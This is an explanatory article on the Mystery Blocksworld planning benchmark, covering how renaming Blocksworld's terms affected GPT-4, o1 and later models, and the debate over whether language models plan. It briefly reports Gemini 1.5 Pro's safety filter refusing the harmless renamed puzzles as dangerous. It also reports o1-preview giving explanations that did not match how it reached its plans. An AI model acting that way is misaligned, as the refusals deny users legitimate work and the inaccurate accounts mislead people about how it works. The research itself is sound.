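# Mystery Blocksworld and the dispute over whether language models can plan

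## Blocksworld, its renamed version and what counts as a plan

Mystery Blocksworld is a planning test for language models. It keeps the rules of Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks, but changes the words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built it to find out whether a model that solves block problems works from the rules in its prompt or depends on familiar wording from its training text.

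GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the renamed ones. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues attributed this gap to pattern matching, an inference that critics have questioned. OpenAI's o1 solved about half of the renamed problems in 2024, and since then the argument has also been about what success on them would show.

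Blocksworld, a children's puzzle, became the test largely because a program can check the answers. A wedding plan or a recipe can look sensible even if nobody has carried it out, and Valmeekam and colleagues complain that human readers give such plans the benefit of the doubt. They divide planning into two tasks. The first is discovering which actions exist, what each requires and what each causes. The second is choosing and ordering actions so that each is possible when its turn comes and none undoes what another has set up. Training on the web helps a language model with the first task, so the Blocksworld prompt supplies the actions and leaves only the second. The puzzle also has a long history in planning research, and most people solve its small problems easily.

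### Classical planning problems

A classical planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain defines predicates and actions. A predicate is a named property or relation, such as "x is clear" (nothing stands on x) or "x is on y". Applying a predicate to particular blocks gives a fact, and a state specifies which facts are true. The usual convention is to list the true facts and treat all others as false. With four blocks there are 25 possible facts: four each for "clear", "on the table" and "holding", twelve for one block on another, and one for the empty hand.

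Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, add effects, which it makes true, and delete effects, which it makes false. If *s* is the set of facts true now, an action *a* is executable when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

An action changes only the facts listed in its effects. A valid plan is a sequence of actions that can be executed in order from the initial state and that ends in a state containing every goal fact. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest possible cost. In Blocksworld every action normally has the same cost, so an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions.

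Blocksworld has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty |
| put down x | holding x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

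Researchers write such domains in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, set out its syntax for a planning contest held that year. In PDDL the first row of the table looks like this, with `?x` standing for any block and `not` marking the delete effects:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
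  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

### The renaming

There are two kinds of disguise. Deceptive renaming uses English words that have meanings of their own but no causal connection with one another. Random renaming uses meaningless strings of letters and digits. The deceptive dictionary has nine entries:

| Ordinary name | Deceptive name |
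|---|---|
| pick up | attack |
| put down | succumb |
| stack | overcome |
| unstack | feast |
| clear | province |
| on the table | planet |
| hand empty | harmony |
| holding | pain |
| on (one block on another) | craves |

The PDDL for picking up a block then reads:

```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (province ?x) (planet ?x) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?x)
               (not (province ?x)) (not (planet ?x)) (not (harmony))))
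```

In PDDL, the two versions differ only in their names. The English prompts, which produced most of the published scores, differ a little more. The ordinary prompt describes a hand and some blocks in everyday language and leaves some of the physics to common sense. For example, it omits that a block is no longer on the table once the hand has picked it up. The renamed prompt is, if anything, more complete. It lists every precondition and effect of all four actions, because nobody could guess from the names that "attack" removes "planet".

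In the random version, the rule that the hand must be holding a block before it can put it down becomes "To perform kip9uw781pv62umn action, the following facts need to be true: a46zhwykn6jvbabk object_0". Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) generated these new strings for their evaluation of o1 in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, in case the older names had entered training data. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no plans for the problems renamed with deceptive words, because the wording led its safety filter to flag the prompts as possibly dangerous content.

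### One problem in two vocabularies

The o1 study by Valmeekam and colleagues includes a problem with four objects, a, b, c and d. At the start, b craves c; a, c and d have "planet"; a, b and d have "province"; and there is harmony. The goal is for c to crave b.

A reader who has never heard of blocks can solve this by working backwards. Only overcoming c from b makes c crave b, and it requires pain c and province b. Attacking c gives pain c but requires province c, which is not true at the start. Feasting b from c supplies province c. It also removes harmony and province b, but succumbing b restores both. The plan therefore has four steps: feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from b. The table lists every true fact at each stage.

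| Step | True facts, ordinary names | True facts, deceptive names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | b on c; a, c, d on the table; a, b, d clear; hand empty | b craves c; planet a, c, d; province a, b, d; harmony |
| 1. Unstack b from c (feast b from c) | holding b; a, c, d on the table; a, c, d clear | pain b; planet a, c, d; province a, c, d |
| 2. Put down b (succumb b) | a, b, c, d on the table; a, b, c, d clear; hand empty | planet a, b, c, d; province a, b, c, d; harmony |
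| 3. Pick up c (attack c) | holding c; a, b, d on the table; a, b, d clear | pain c; planet a, b, d; province a, b, d |
| 4. Stack c on b (overcome c from b) | c on b; a, b, d on the table; a, c, d clear; hand empty | c craves b; planet a, b, d; province a, c, d; harmony |

In ordinary words, block b sits on block c, and the goal is to have c on b. The shortest possible plan takes four steps, because the hand must lift b, put it down, lift c and put it on b. The goal doesn't specify where b ends up, so the hand can put b on the table, on a or on d, which gives three optimal plans.

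The whole puzzle can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. Four blocks have 73 arrangements with the hand empty and 52 with a block in the hand, for a total of 125 points. Five blocks give 866. Renaming changes the graph's labels but not its structure. Whether a plan is valid depends only on whether certain sets of facts contain others, and a consistent one-to-one change of names does not affect this. A plan is therefore valid under the ordinary names exactly when its translation is valid under the new ones, and the shortest plans have the same length.

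A classical planner is a program that searches this graph. It checks a precondition such as `handempty` by matching the symbol against the current state, so renaming the symbol to `harmony` makes no difference. Valmeekam and colleagues report that Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all 600 test problems under the ordinary, deceptive and random names, in an average of 0.265 seconds each. Their earlier study included LPG, a planner that repairs a draft plan until it works. Starting from an empty draft, LPG took an average of 15.8 search steps with either vocabulary.

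### From McDermott's disguised domain to PlanBench

The practice of disguising a planning problem by renaming its parts is older than language models. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, devised a domain called Mystery for the first International Planning Competition, held in Pittsburgh in June 1998. It was a transport problem in which vehicles with limited fuel carry cargo, but its vocabulary consisted of what the short competition history *AIPS Competitions* calls "semantically useless names". McDermott wanted to check that the competing planners were domain-independent, meaning that they would work on any problem in the right notation and had no built-in knowledge of trucks or parcels.

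Five programs took part in the 1998 planning competition. In *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, McDermott (2000) credited the shared notation with making that possible. According to ICAPS's results page, *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, many of the plans they found were 30 or 40 steps long and some were longer than 100. The problems that researchers later gave to language models need short plans by comparison.

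The Arizona State group published the first version of its benchmark in June 2022. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on seven kinds of task, all in Blocksworld with its ordinary names. The renamed results had appeared by February 2023, in the first version of the *Planning Abilities* study. Valmeekam and colleagues borrowed McDermott's idea but applied it to Blocksworld instead of his transport problem, because they already had models' scores on ordinary Blocksworld and could compare the two versions directly.

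The group named the benchmark PlanBench in a rewritten version of the 2022 paper, which it presented in 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) added Logistics, a second domain with trucks and aeroplanes, and disguised versions of both domains. The collection grew to about 26,250 prompts for eight kinds of task. The group counts two of these, finding any valid plan and finding an optimal one, as actual planning problems and treats the other six as simpler, auxiliary tasks. In some of the six, the model must also produce a plan, for example a new one after something unexpected has happened. In others, it must check a given plan or predict the state after a series of actions. The Mystery Blocksworld scores that researchers usually quote come from the task of finding any valid plan.

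### The test set and its marking

The standard set for that task has 600 problems with three to five blocks. Their optimal plans take 2 to 16 steps, and most take at most 8. A problem generator from the planning competitions produced the problems in PDDL, and fixed templates turn each one into English. The prompt contains either no solved example (zero-shot) or one (one-shot).

To mark a model's answer, a program extracts the list of actions and translates it back into PDDL. For o1, which did not always keep to the requested format, Valmeekam and colleagues had a small language model do this translation. VAL, a plan validator that planning researchers have used since 2004, then checks the plan against the domain and the problem. In PlanBench, an answer counts as wrong if the program cannot extract a plan from it. There is no partial credit, so a single impossible action fails the whole plan.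 The score is the share of the 600 problems for which the model gave a valid plan.

Two of GPT-4's answers show the difference between an inefficient plan and an invalid one. In one ordinary problem, yellow stood on orange and red on blue, and the goal was to put orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow and then red to the table, then stacked orange on red. Moving red was unnecessary and made the plan six steps instead of four, but the plan was valid and passed. In the renamed problem with the same pattern, a craved b, d craved c, and the goal was for c to crave a. GPT-4's plan began with feast a from b and succumb a, both of which were executable. The third action, attack d, requires planet d, which was false because d still craved c, so the plan failed there. In ordinary Blocksworld terms, GPT-4 had tried to pick up from the table a block that was standing on another block.

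## The argument that language models match patterns instead of planning

The Arizona State group takes the failures on renamed problems as evidence that language models do not plan, in the sense of ordering known actions so that they fit together. Kambhampati says they instead perform approximate retrieval, recombining remembered text into a plausible answer without working out whether every step is possible. Retrieval could produce correct plans for ordinary Blocksworld because the models' training text contains many descriptions of people picking things up and stacking them.

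Kambhampati grants that language models are good at one part of planning, knowing which actions exist. Valmeekam and colleagues contend that most published examples of models "planning" show only this knowledge, because the steps of a wedding or a recipe hardly interfere with one another, or because a lenient judge overlooks the conflicts when they do. In Blocksworld the steps do interfere, since the hand can hold only one block at a time.

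The argument from renaming has three premises:

1. Renaming leaves the problem unchanged.
2. A system that planned from the rules in its prompt would therefore do as well with the new names.
3. Language models do far worse with the new names.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the models solved ordinary problems by relying on familiar patterns in text, and they became more confident of this during 2023. In the February version of their study, GPT-3 solved none of 600 deceptively renamed problems, and InstructGPT-3, a version trained to follow instructions, solved 7. They wrote then only that models "might not be reasoning at an abstract level". After testing GPT-4, they wrote that any success was "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning", because changing the names should not affect reasoning.

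### GPT-4's scores in 2023

The table shows how many of the 600 problems GPT-4 solved under each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Deceptive names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 (35.0%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| English, one solved example | 206 (34.3%) | 26 (4.3%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| English, one example with every state written out | 214 (35.7%) | 54 (9.0%) | – |
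| PDDL, no example | 106 (17.7%) | 3 (0.5%) | – |
| PDDL, one solved example | 75 (12.5%) | 17 (2.8%) | – |

In the third row, the example listed the facts before and after each action and explained why the action was allowed. GPT-4 had to write its answer in the same way. Valmeekam and colleagues saw no significant benefit from this. That is fair for the ordinary scores, but with deceptive names the count more than doubled, from 26 to 54. GPT-4 may therefore have struggled partly because it had to keep track of the facts without writing them down.

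OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5 solved 37 ordinary problems when given an example, but no renamed ones, and it usually answered that a renamed problem had no solution. InstructGPT-3 solved 41 ordinary problems and 14 deceptive ones. Its success on ordinary problems also depended on which solved example the prompt contained. When the group repeated problems it had solved but used a different example, its accuracy dropped further.

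By 2024, models had become much better at the ordinary puzzle without improving on the renamed one. In Valmeekam and colleagues' study of o1, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, given no example, solved 376 ordinary problems and 5 deceptively renamed ones. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 356 and none. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o solved 241 and 213 ordinary problems, but only one renamed problem between them. If models had improved on ordinary Blocksworld by making better use of the stated rules, their scores on the renamed version should have risen too.

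### Partial credit, feedback and further training

A test without partial credit could hide plans that were nearly right. Valmeekam and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4's plans to the planner LPG as drafts to repair. With ordinary names, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's draft, compared with 15.8 from an empty one. With deceptive names, it needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's draft, slightly more than from an empty one but fewer than from a random draft of the same length (20.5). GPT-4's failed plans often contained useful parts when the problems had ordinary names, but few when the problems were renamed.

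The group also graded GPT-4's plans for the ordinary puzzle under much looser rules that ignored every precondition and delete effect. Any action was then possible at any time, and no action could make a fact false. A plan passed if it included actions that produced all the goal facts. About 39% of the plans still failed, so GPT-4's errors went beyond putting the right actions in the wrong order.

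In another experiment, the group took 50 ordinary and 50 deceptively renamed problems that GPT-4 had failed, ran each plan through the validator VAL and sent GPT-4 a description of the fault, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 repaired 41 of the 50 ordinary plans, in an average of 3.7 rounds, but only 5 of the 50 renamed ones. The renamed problems were if anything easier, because they came from almost the whole set, while the ordinary sample left out the third that GPT-4 had already solved. The choice of problems can therefore hardly explain the difference. The 41 repairs are weaker evidence that GPT-4 could plan, because VAL found the errors and GPT-4 had many attempts.

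Further training on Blocksworld raised scores on the familiar version. Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1,000 ordinary problems and their plans. It then solved 122 of the 600 test problems (20.3%), compared with 6 before, and they concluded that such training had limited value. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 problems in each of eight domains. It solved 98.5% of new Blocksworld problems whose plans were as long as those in training, but 13.5% of problems with longer plans. On renamed Blocksworld it scored 0%, and none of its plans could be executed.

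The model ignored the new vocabulary and wrote actions from the original puzzle, such as "put down object 1", although the prompt mentioned no object 1. It did so even when Huang and colleagues supplied the first action of the renamed plan. Its actions often formed a possible sequence in ordinary Blocksworld, but the blocks in them did not correspond to the objects in the prompt. Huang and colleagues offer an "optimistic interpretation", that the model had connected the disguised puzzle with the original. Even so, it could not use the connection to solve the disguised puzzle.

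They also tried ten other training methods, and every one scored 0% on the renamed problems. But one of these methods produced executable, though not valid, plans for every problem in two new domains described in ordinary words. Unfamiliar words therefore hurt this model's performance more than unfamiliar domains did. That is close to what Kambhampati means by approximate retrieval, but the training may have taught this small model to repeat fixed phrases, and GPT-4 had no such training.

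### Whether new names should make no difference

Critics of the test doubt that a system able to plan would score as well after the renaming, partly because of how the prompts are written. In the deceptive version, "feast b from c" means taking b off c, but "overcome c from b" means putting c on b, so "from" marks movement in opposite directions. The starting facts come in fragments such as "harmony, planet object a". A person would struggle to copy the sixteen-character names of the random version correctly, let alone reason with them. The prompt without an example also ended by asking for just the actions, which discouraged GPT-4 from writing out the intermediate states. On this view, a low score might reflect trouble with reading or memory more than an inability to plan.

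The PDDL prompts are a partial answer, because they contain no English grammar. GPT-4's score still fell from 106 problems to 3 without an example, and from 75 to 17 with one. It kept a larger share of its ordinary score in the one-example PDDL test (23%) than in the English one (13%), so clumsy English may explain a little of the gap. The renamed prompt that Huang and colleagues used has more natural sentences, such as "I can only succumb an object if there is pain with the object", and their model still failed. However, their prompt also mistakenly describes a province as an object that craves nothing, whereas the rule requires an object that nothing craves.

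Valmeekam and colleagues replied more directly by telling GPT-4 what the obscure words meant. Their prompt explained that the objects were blocks and translated every fact and action, so that "harmony", for example, meant an empty hand. It also suggested translating the problem, solving it and translating the answer back. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. The group argues that language models translate well and that GPT-4 could solve about 35% of the ordinary problems, so it should have come much closer to 35% if it could combine the two skills. This is good evidence that the obscure wording was not the only obstacle. It is less clear that GPT-4 failed at planning in particular, since mistranslating a single fact would also spoil the plan.

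### How people cope with unfamiliar problems

The group's human baseline does not show how a capable planner would score on the renamed version, because participants saw only the ordinary names. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, with a solved example and the same description that the models received. Of these, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of the 39 plans were optimal. All 11 failed plans included an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. In a second study, also with the ordinary names, 39 of 49 people working without help succeeded. The case against GPT-4 would be much stronger if people did almost as well with renamed terms such as "attack" and "harmony". If most of them failed, a low score could not show that a solver was unable to plan.

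Research on other puzzles suggests that people would do somewhat worse on renamed Blocksworld. The closest parallel is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Psychologists have retold it as a story about monsters who pass globes to one another or change the globes' sizes. As with renamed Blocksworld, the graph of states and moves stays the same. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, report that in earlier experiments the hardest version took people up to 16 times as long as the original with disks and pegs, which was the easiest.

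They attribute the difference to working memory. To check a move in the size-changing story, a person has to imagine the globe at its new size and compare it with other globes. While people were still learning such rules, they could not plan even two moves ahead and made no net progress towards the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they finished quickly, at about the same speed in every version. Presentation can also matter when the story stays the same. *Thinking With a Mouse* describes an experiment in which people who could manipulate the globes directly solved the size-changing version in half the time that others needed with pencil and paper.

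These results count against the assumption that anyone who can plan will plan equally well however a problem is presented. The comparison with GPT-4 is inexact, though, because the monster stories change what a player must imagine to check a move, whereas renamed Blocksworld changes only the wording of the rules. The people also had time to practise and learned from illegal moves, while GPT-4 usually had to answer in one attempt.

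Unfamiliar content affects logical reasoning too. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models problems with the same logical form but different subject matter. When judging whether a conclusion followed from two statements, both tended to accept believable conclusions even when the argument was invalid. Both were also better at testing rules about realistic situations than arbitrary rules. Even academic mathematicians got less than half of the arbitrary rule problems right in earlier research that the paper cites.

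Content made little difference, however, on simple inferences, such as concluding from "puddles are bigger than seas" that seas are smaller than puddles. Checking one precondition in renamed Blocksworld is about as simple, but people might find it hard to do many such checks in a row while the list of true facts keeps changing.

### From a lower score to pattern matching

Because one impossible action fails the whole plan, a small drop in accuracy per action can cause a large fall in the score. If a model gets each action right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a plan of *n* actions with probability *pⁿ*. Huang and colleagues point out that even 99% reliability per action gives only a 36.6% chance of completing 100 actions. For a six-action plan, GPT-4's fall from 34.3% to 4.3% with one solved example would correspond to a fall in *p* from about 84% to 59%. A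 model with that lower accuracy could still be using the rules some of the time. The fall to one problem in 600 without a solved example is harder to explain this way, since *p* would have to drop to about 34%.

By the same calculation, GPT-4 should also have done better on problems with shorter plans. Valmeekam and colleagues report that its success on ordinary problems did not vary with plan length as expected, and they take this as a sign that it was predicting text without working through the problem. This evidence for pattern matching does not depend on the renaming.

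The scores are good evidence that GPT-4 did not plan from the stated rules alone, because a system that did would not need the ordinary names. The stronger claim that its successes with ordinary names involved no planning requires a further assumption, that new names disable only the recall of familiar text. On that assumption, the renamed score measures how often GPT-4 planned from the rules, which was almost never. But ordinary names can also help a system that does use the rules, by making them easier to read or by suggesting which actions to try first.

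A single answer can also combine recall and planning. Any Blocksworld problem with an achievable goal can be solved by a simple method, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. GPT-4's six-step plan for the coloured blocks followed this method. A model may remember the method from its training text, but to apply it to a new arrangement it still has to work out which blocks are clear and which blocks must go under which.

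Dependence on names can be a matter of degree. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that a model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% when none of Blocksworld's predicates were renamed to 40.0% when all of them were, a loss of about two-fifths of its successes.

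## What OpenAI's o1 could and could not do

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, together with the smaller and cheaper o1-mini. Earlier language models usually began answering immediately unless the prompt told them to reason first. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length in writing before it answered, but hid this text from users and said little about the training. Valmeekam and colleagues, who tested both models within a week of their release, guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o that had learned from practice problems which reasoning steps tend to lead to correct answers. They compared it to the Go program AlphaGo, with lines of reasoning in place of moves.

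The group had called earlier models approximate retrievers, but they wrote that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be an "approximate reasoner", and they put it in a new class, the large reasoning model. This narrowed their earlier claim. If o1 did well on renamed problems, it would show that a system built on a language model could solve them without the familiar words, though not that GPT-4 had been planning.

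### Scores on the renamed problems

Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B scored highest with ordinary names, at 62.7%, and GPT-4 scored highest with deceptive ones, at 4.3%. The table shows how many of the same 600 problems the new models solved.

| Model and prompt | Ordinary names | Deceptive names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, no example | 587 (97.8%) | 317 (52.8%) | 224 (37.3%) |
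| o1-preview, one solved example | – | 247 (41.2%) | – |
| o1-mini, no example | 340 (56.7%) | 115 (19.2%) | – |

A follow-up study the next month, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found that o1-mini solved 3.5% of problems with random names. Giving o1-preview a solved example made it perform worse, although an example had helped GPT-4 with the deceptive names. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem with ordinary names, 83 with deceptive ones and 111 with random ones.

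The 224 problems with random names are the best evidence that o1-preview could plan from stated rules. Valmeekam and colleagues had just generated the names, so o1-preview could not have seen them in training. The model may have recognised the structure of Blocksworld, but it still had to match each name to its role and use those matches consistently throughout the plan. GPT-4 could rarely do this even when the prompt supplied the translation.

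Familiar names still helped o1-preview a great deal. Its accuracy fell from 97.8% with ordinary names to 52.8% with deceptive ones. For a plan of six actions, this means accuracy per action fell from about 99.6% to 90%, if errors are independent. A system that used only the rules would do equally well with either set of names. By the same calculation, though, o1-preview was more reliable per action with deceptive names than GPT-4 had been with ordinary ones.

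The further drop, from 317 problems to 224, may be partly due to the prompt as well as the names. In the body of their paper, Valmeekam and colleagues describe the random version as using PDDL, but the sample prompt in the appendix is in English. If they used PDDL, they changed the notation along with the names. The English sample states the rules in terms of "object_0" and "object_1", which are also the names of two objects in the problem, so a reader could take the rules to apply only to those two. Either way, the drop doesn't reliably show how much harder random strings are than misleading words.

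The appendix also contains o1-preview's answers to the four-object problem in which c has to crave b. With deceptive names, the model found the four-step plan and correctly listed each action's preconditions and effects. With random names, it found the same plan but said that the first action "reverses the relationship" between two objects, when the action only removes it. The explanation o1-preview gives a user therefore may not reflect how it reached its plan.

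### Longer problems

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1's gains were "not general or robust", partly because of a test that required longer plans. They gave o1-preview 110 problems with ordinary names and 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps. It solved 26 of them (23.6%), most of which needed fewer than 28 steps.

The greater length of the plans only partly explains the result. At 99.6% accuracy per action, o1-preview would have completed about nine in ten plans of 30 actions, so its errors must also have become more frequent. One likely reason is that the model had more blocks to keep track of. Another is that the group wrote these problems in PDDL, whereas the short ones had been in English. GPT-4's score on ordinary problems had halved when the prompt changed from English to PDDL. The group also suspected that the preview version had a limit on the length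 of its reasoning, because that length levelled off on harder problems.

In one answer in the appendix, o1-preview gave a nearly correct plan of 22 actions that failed at the fourth. Six blocks stood in a single tower, in the order d, b, f, e, c, a from top to bottom, and the goal was the order d, b, c, a, f, e. The model put d on the table, lifted b and then tried to stack b on c, although e was still on c. If it had put b on the table instead and left out the next two actions, the rest of the plan would have worked, and the plan would have had 20 actions, the fewest possible.

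### Goals that no plan can reach

A good planner should also recognise when a goal is impossible. The group took 100 of the short problems and made each goal impossible by adding a condition that conflicted with the rest. In one, block c had to be on block d while d was on c. With ordinary names, o1-preview correctly identified 27 of the problems as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote out a full plan that could not work for the other 54. With random names, the figures were 16, 5 and 79.

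The prompt asked for a plan and nothing else, which made it awkward for o1-preview to answer that no plan existed. Some of its empty plans may have meant just that. Valmeekam and colleagues counted them as wrong, reasoning that an empty plan is correct only if the goal already holds. Counting them as right would raise the scores to 46% and 21%, which are still poor.

o1-preview's answers to solvable problems help in judging these figures. With ordinary names it never called a solvable problem impossible, so its 27 correct verdicts meant something. With random names it called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, compared with 16% of the unsolvable ones. A verdict of "impossible" there carried very little information.

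Sometimes o1-preview justified a wrong answer by misapplying the rules. In one case, it counted a goal condition as met because it had been true earlier in the plan. In another, it counted block a as being on block c because a was on b and b was on c. The group used PDDL for the unsolvable problems to rule out such readings of "on".

### Cost, guarantees and LLM-Modulo

o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.65 for GPT-4o. OpenAI charged for the hidden working-out at the same rate as for visible text, and users could not control its length. The group spent $1,897.55 on the o1 tests in less than a week. Fast Downward, which had solved every problem in a fraction of a second, ran on a personal computer for practically nothing. It also guarantees that its plans are correct, whereas a user of o1-preview has to check each plan to find out whether it works.

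These are good reasons to use Fast Downward for stacking blocks, but they have little bearing on whether o1 can plan. A person would also be slower and more expensive than Fast Downward. A more relevant comparison is between o1 and other ways of spending the same money on language models. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the research, calls accuracy alone "misleading and incomplete" and presents a case study in which other methods did as well as o1 at the same price. If that holds widely, some of o1's advantage came from the amount of computation it used on each answer.

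The group's preferred alternative is a system that combines a language model with a separate checker. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe it as a loop:

1. The language model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. One or more outside programs check the plan. For Blocksworld, the validator VAL can do this.
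3. If the plan has a fault, the system puts a description of the fault into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
4. The loop stops when a plan passes every check or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

Any plan that passes the checker is valid if the checker's rules are right. But the loop produces one only if the language model eventually proposes it. The model can also translate plans into the checker's notation or help experts write the rules.

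Kambhampati and colleagues insist on an outside checker because they found that GPT-4 could not check its own solutions. They asked it to solve graph-colouring problems, in which connected points must have different colours, and then to criticise its answers. It was no better at checking than at solving. Self-criticism made its results worse, because it failed to recognise the correct colourings it happened to produce and replaced them with wrong ones.

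GPT-4's repair of failed plans with VAL's help was an early trial of this loop. In the October 2024 follow-up, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview in the same way and report that its accuracy on the long problems rose from 23.65% to 98.2% in seven rounds. Most of its failed plans could evidently be repaired, like the one for the six-block tower, but the checker found the errors, as it had for GPT-4.

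The loop has no practical advantage for block stacking, because anyone who has written the rules for VAL can give the same rules to Fast Downward. It is more useful where people can formalise only some of the requirements, or where a full search would take too long. Someone still has to build the checker, which Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge can be a lot of work.

### What the scores meant for AI forecasts

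Some readers had been using the block problems to judge how soon AI might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match people across most intellectual work. In June 2024 eggsyntax, a user of the online forum LessWrong, published *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. Eggsyntax argued that if language models cannot reason carefully about unfamiliar problems, AGI needs at least one more breakthrough and is probably further off than it looks. If they can, larger models of the same kind might be enough.

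eggsyntax treated the renamed block problems as the strongest evidence that larger models would not be enough, because scores on them had stayed near zero while scores on the ordinary version rose. In a footnote, eggsyntax also complained about the awkward wording of the renamed prompts.

Four months later, o1's results changed eggsyntax's mind. In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax singled out the jump to 52.8% on renamed problems as a reason to expect AGI sooner, and raised from 65% to 80% the estimated chance that current methods, with added tools, would lead to AI capable of original AI research. o1's extra computation did not matter much to eggsyntax, since the question was whether language models could reason this way at all, and companies would happily pay for better answers to important problems.

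A footnote in the second post accuses Valmeekam and colleagues of "goalpost-moving". The charge is fair about cost, which PlanBench had not measured before. The group explains that an ordinary model's running time depends only on how much text it writes, whereas o1 varies its effort with the problem. The charge is weaker about length, because the same researchers had objected earlier in 2024, before o1 existed, that step-by-step prompting broke down on larger problems.

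The two sides also made different claims. Valmeekam and colleagues said that o1 was unreliable. eggsyntax agreed, explaining in the comments on the post that o1 had only overturned the best evidence against language models having any general reasoning ability. The results on the randomly renamed problems support this claim for planning from new rules, but a forecast about AGI requires a much larger inference. One reader objected that people supply the language, the well-defined problem and the means of acting on the answer, and that dealing with the world without this help might be far harder than reasoning in words.

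### Block stacking in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) brought the argument about length to a much wider audience. The study tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, including block stacking and the Tower of Hanoi, without renaming anything, and made each puzzle larger until the models failed. In the block puzzle, the model had to merge two stacks into one in alternating order, with a third space to work in.

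Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could no longer solve the block puzzle once it had 30 or more blocks. As the various puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, the models also tended to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Critics soon found faults in the experiments. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, showed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models were bound to fail them. The block-stacking prompt had asked for the shortest solution, although any valid one counted as correct. Asking for the shortest makes the task much harder, because a simple method quickly finds a plan close to the shortest, but no known method efficiently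 finds the shortest in all large problems.

Shojaee and colleagues later removed the impossible puzzles, and the block-stacking prompt in their revised version requires only a sequence of moves. They also defended their main result. With eight disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake after about 40, long before they could have run out of space. However, the block puzzle had only one arrangement for each number of blocks, so repeated attempts at a given size provide little evidence about performance on other arrangements.

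Even if every figure is right, a mistake in 255 moves is weak evidence that a solver cannot reason. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake, and would do better to write a short program. Lawsen asked several models for such a program for 15 disks, and they did very well, though in only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is probably in the training data, so writing it out shows little about reasoning. The comparison with human mistakes is also less convincing for the Arizona State group's test, in which o1-preview failed three-quarters of problems whose shortest plans had at most 40 steps.

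## Newer models on renamed problems, and whether success shows planning

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved almost as many renamed problems as the best classical planner, and many of them were far larger than those o1-preview had failed to solve. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared it with other language models and three classical planners in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they published in November 2025 and revised in 2026 to include the latest Gemini models.

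### Fresh problems in eight domains

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, so that the tasks were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The domains include Blocksworld; Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid; and Miconic, in which a lift delivers passengers to their floors. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench, and some plans take more than 1,000 steps.

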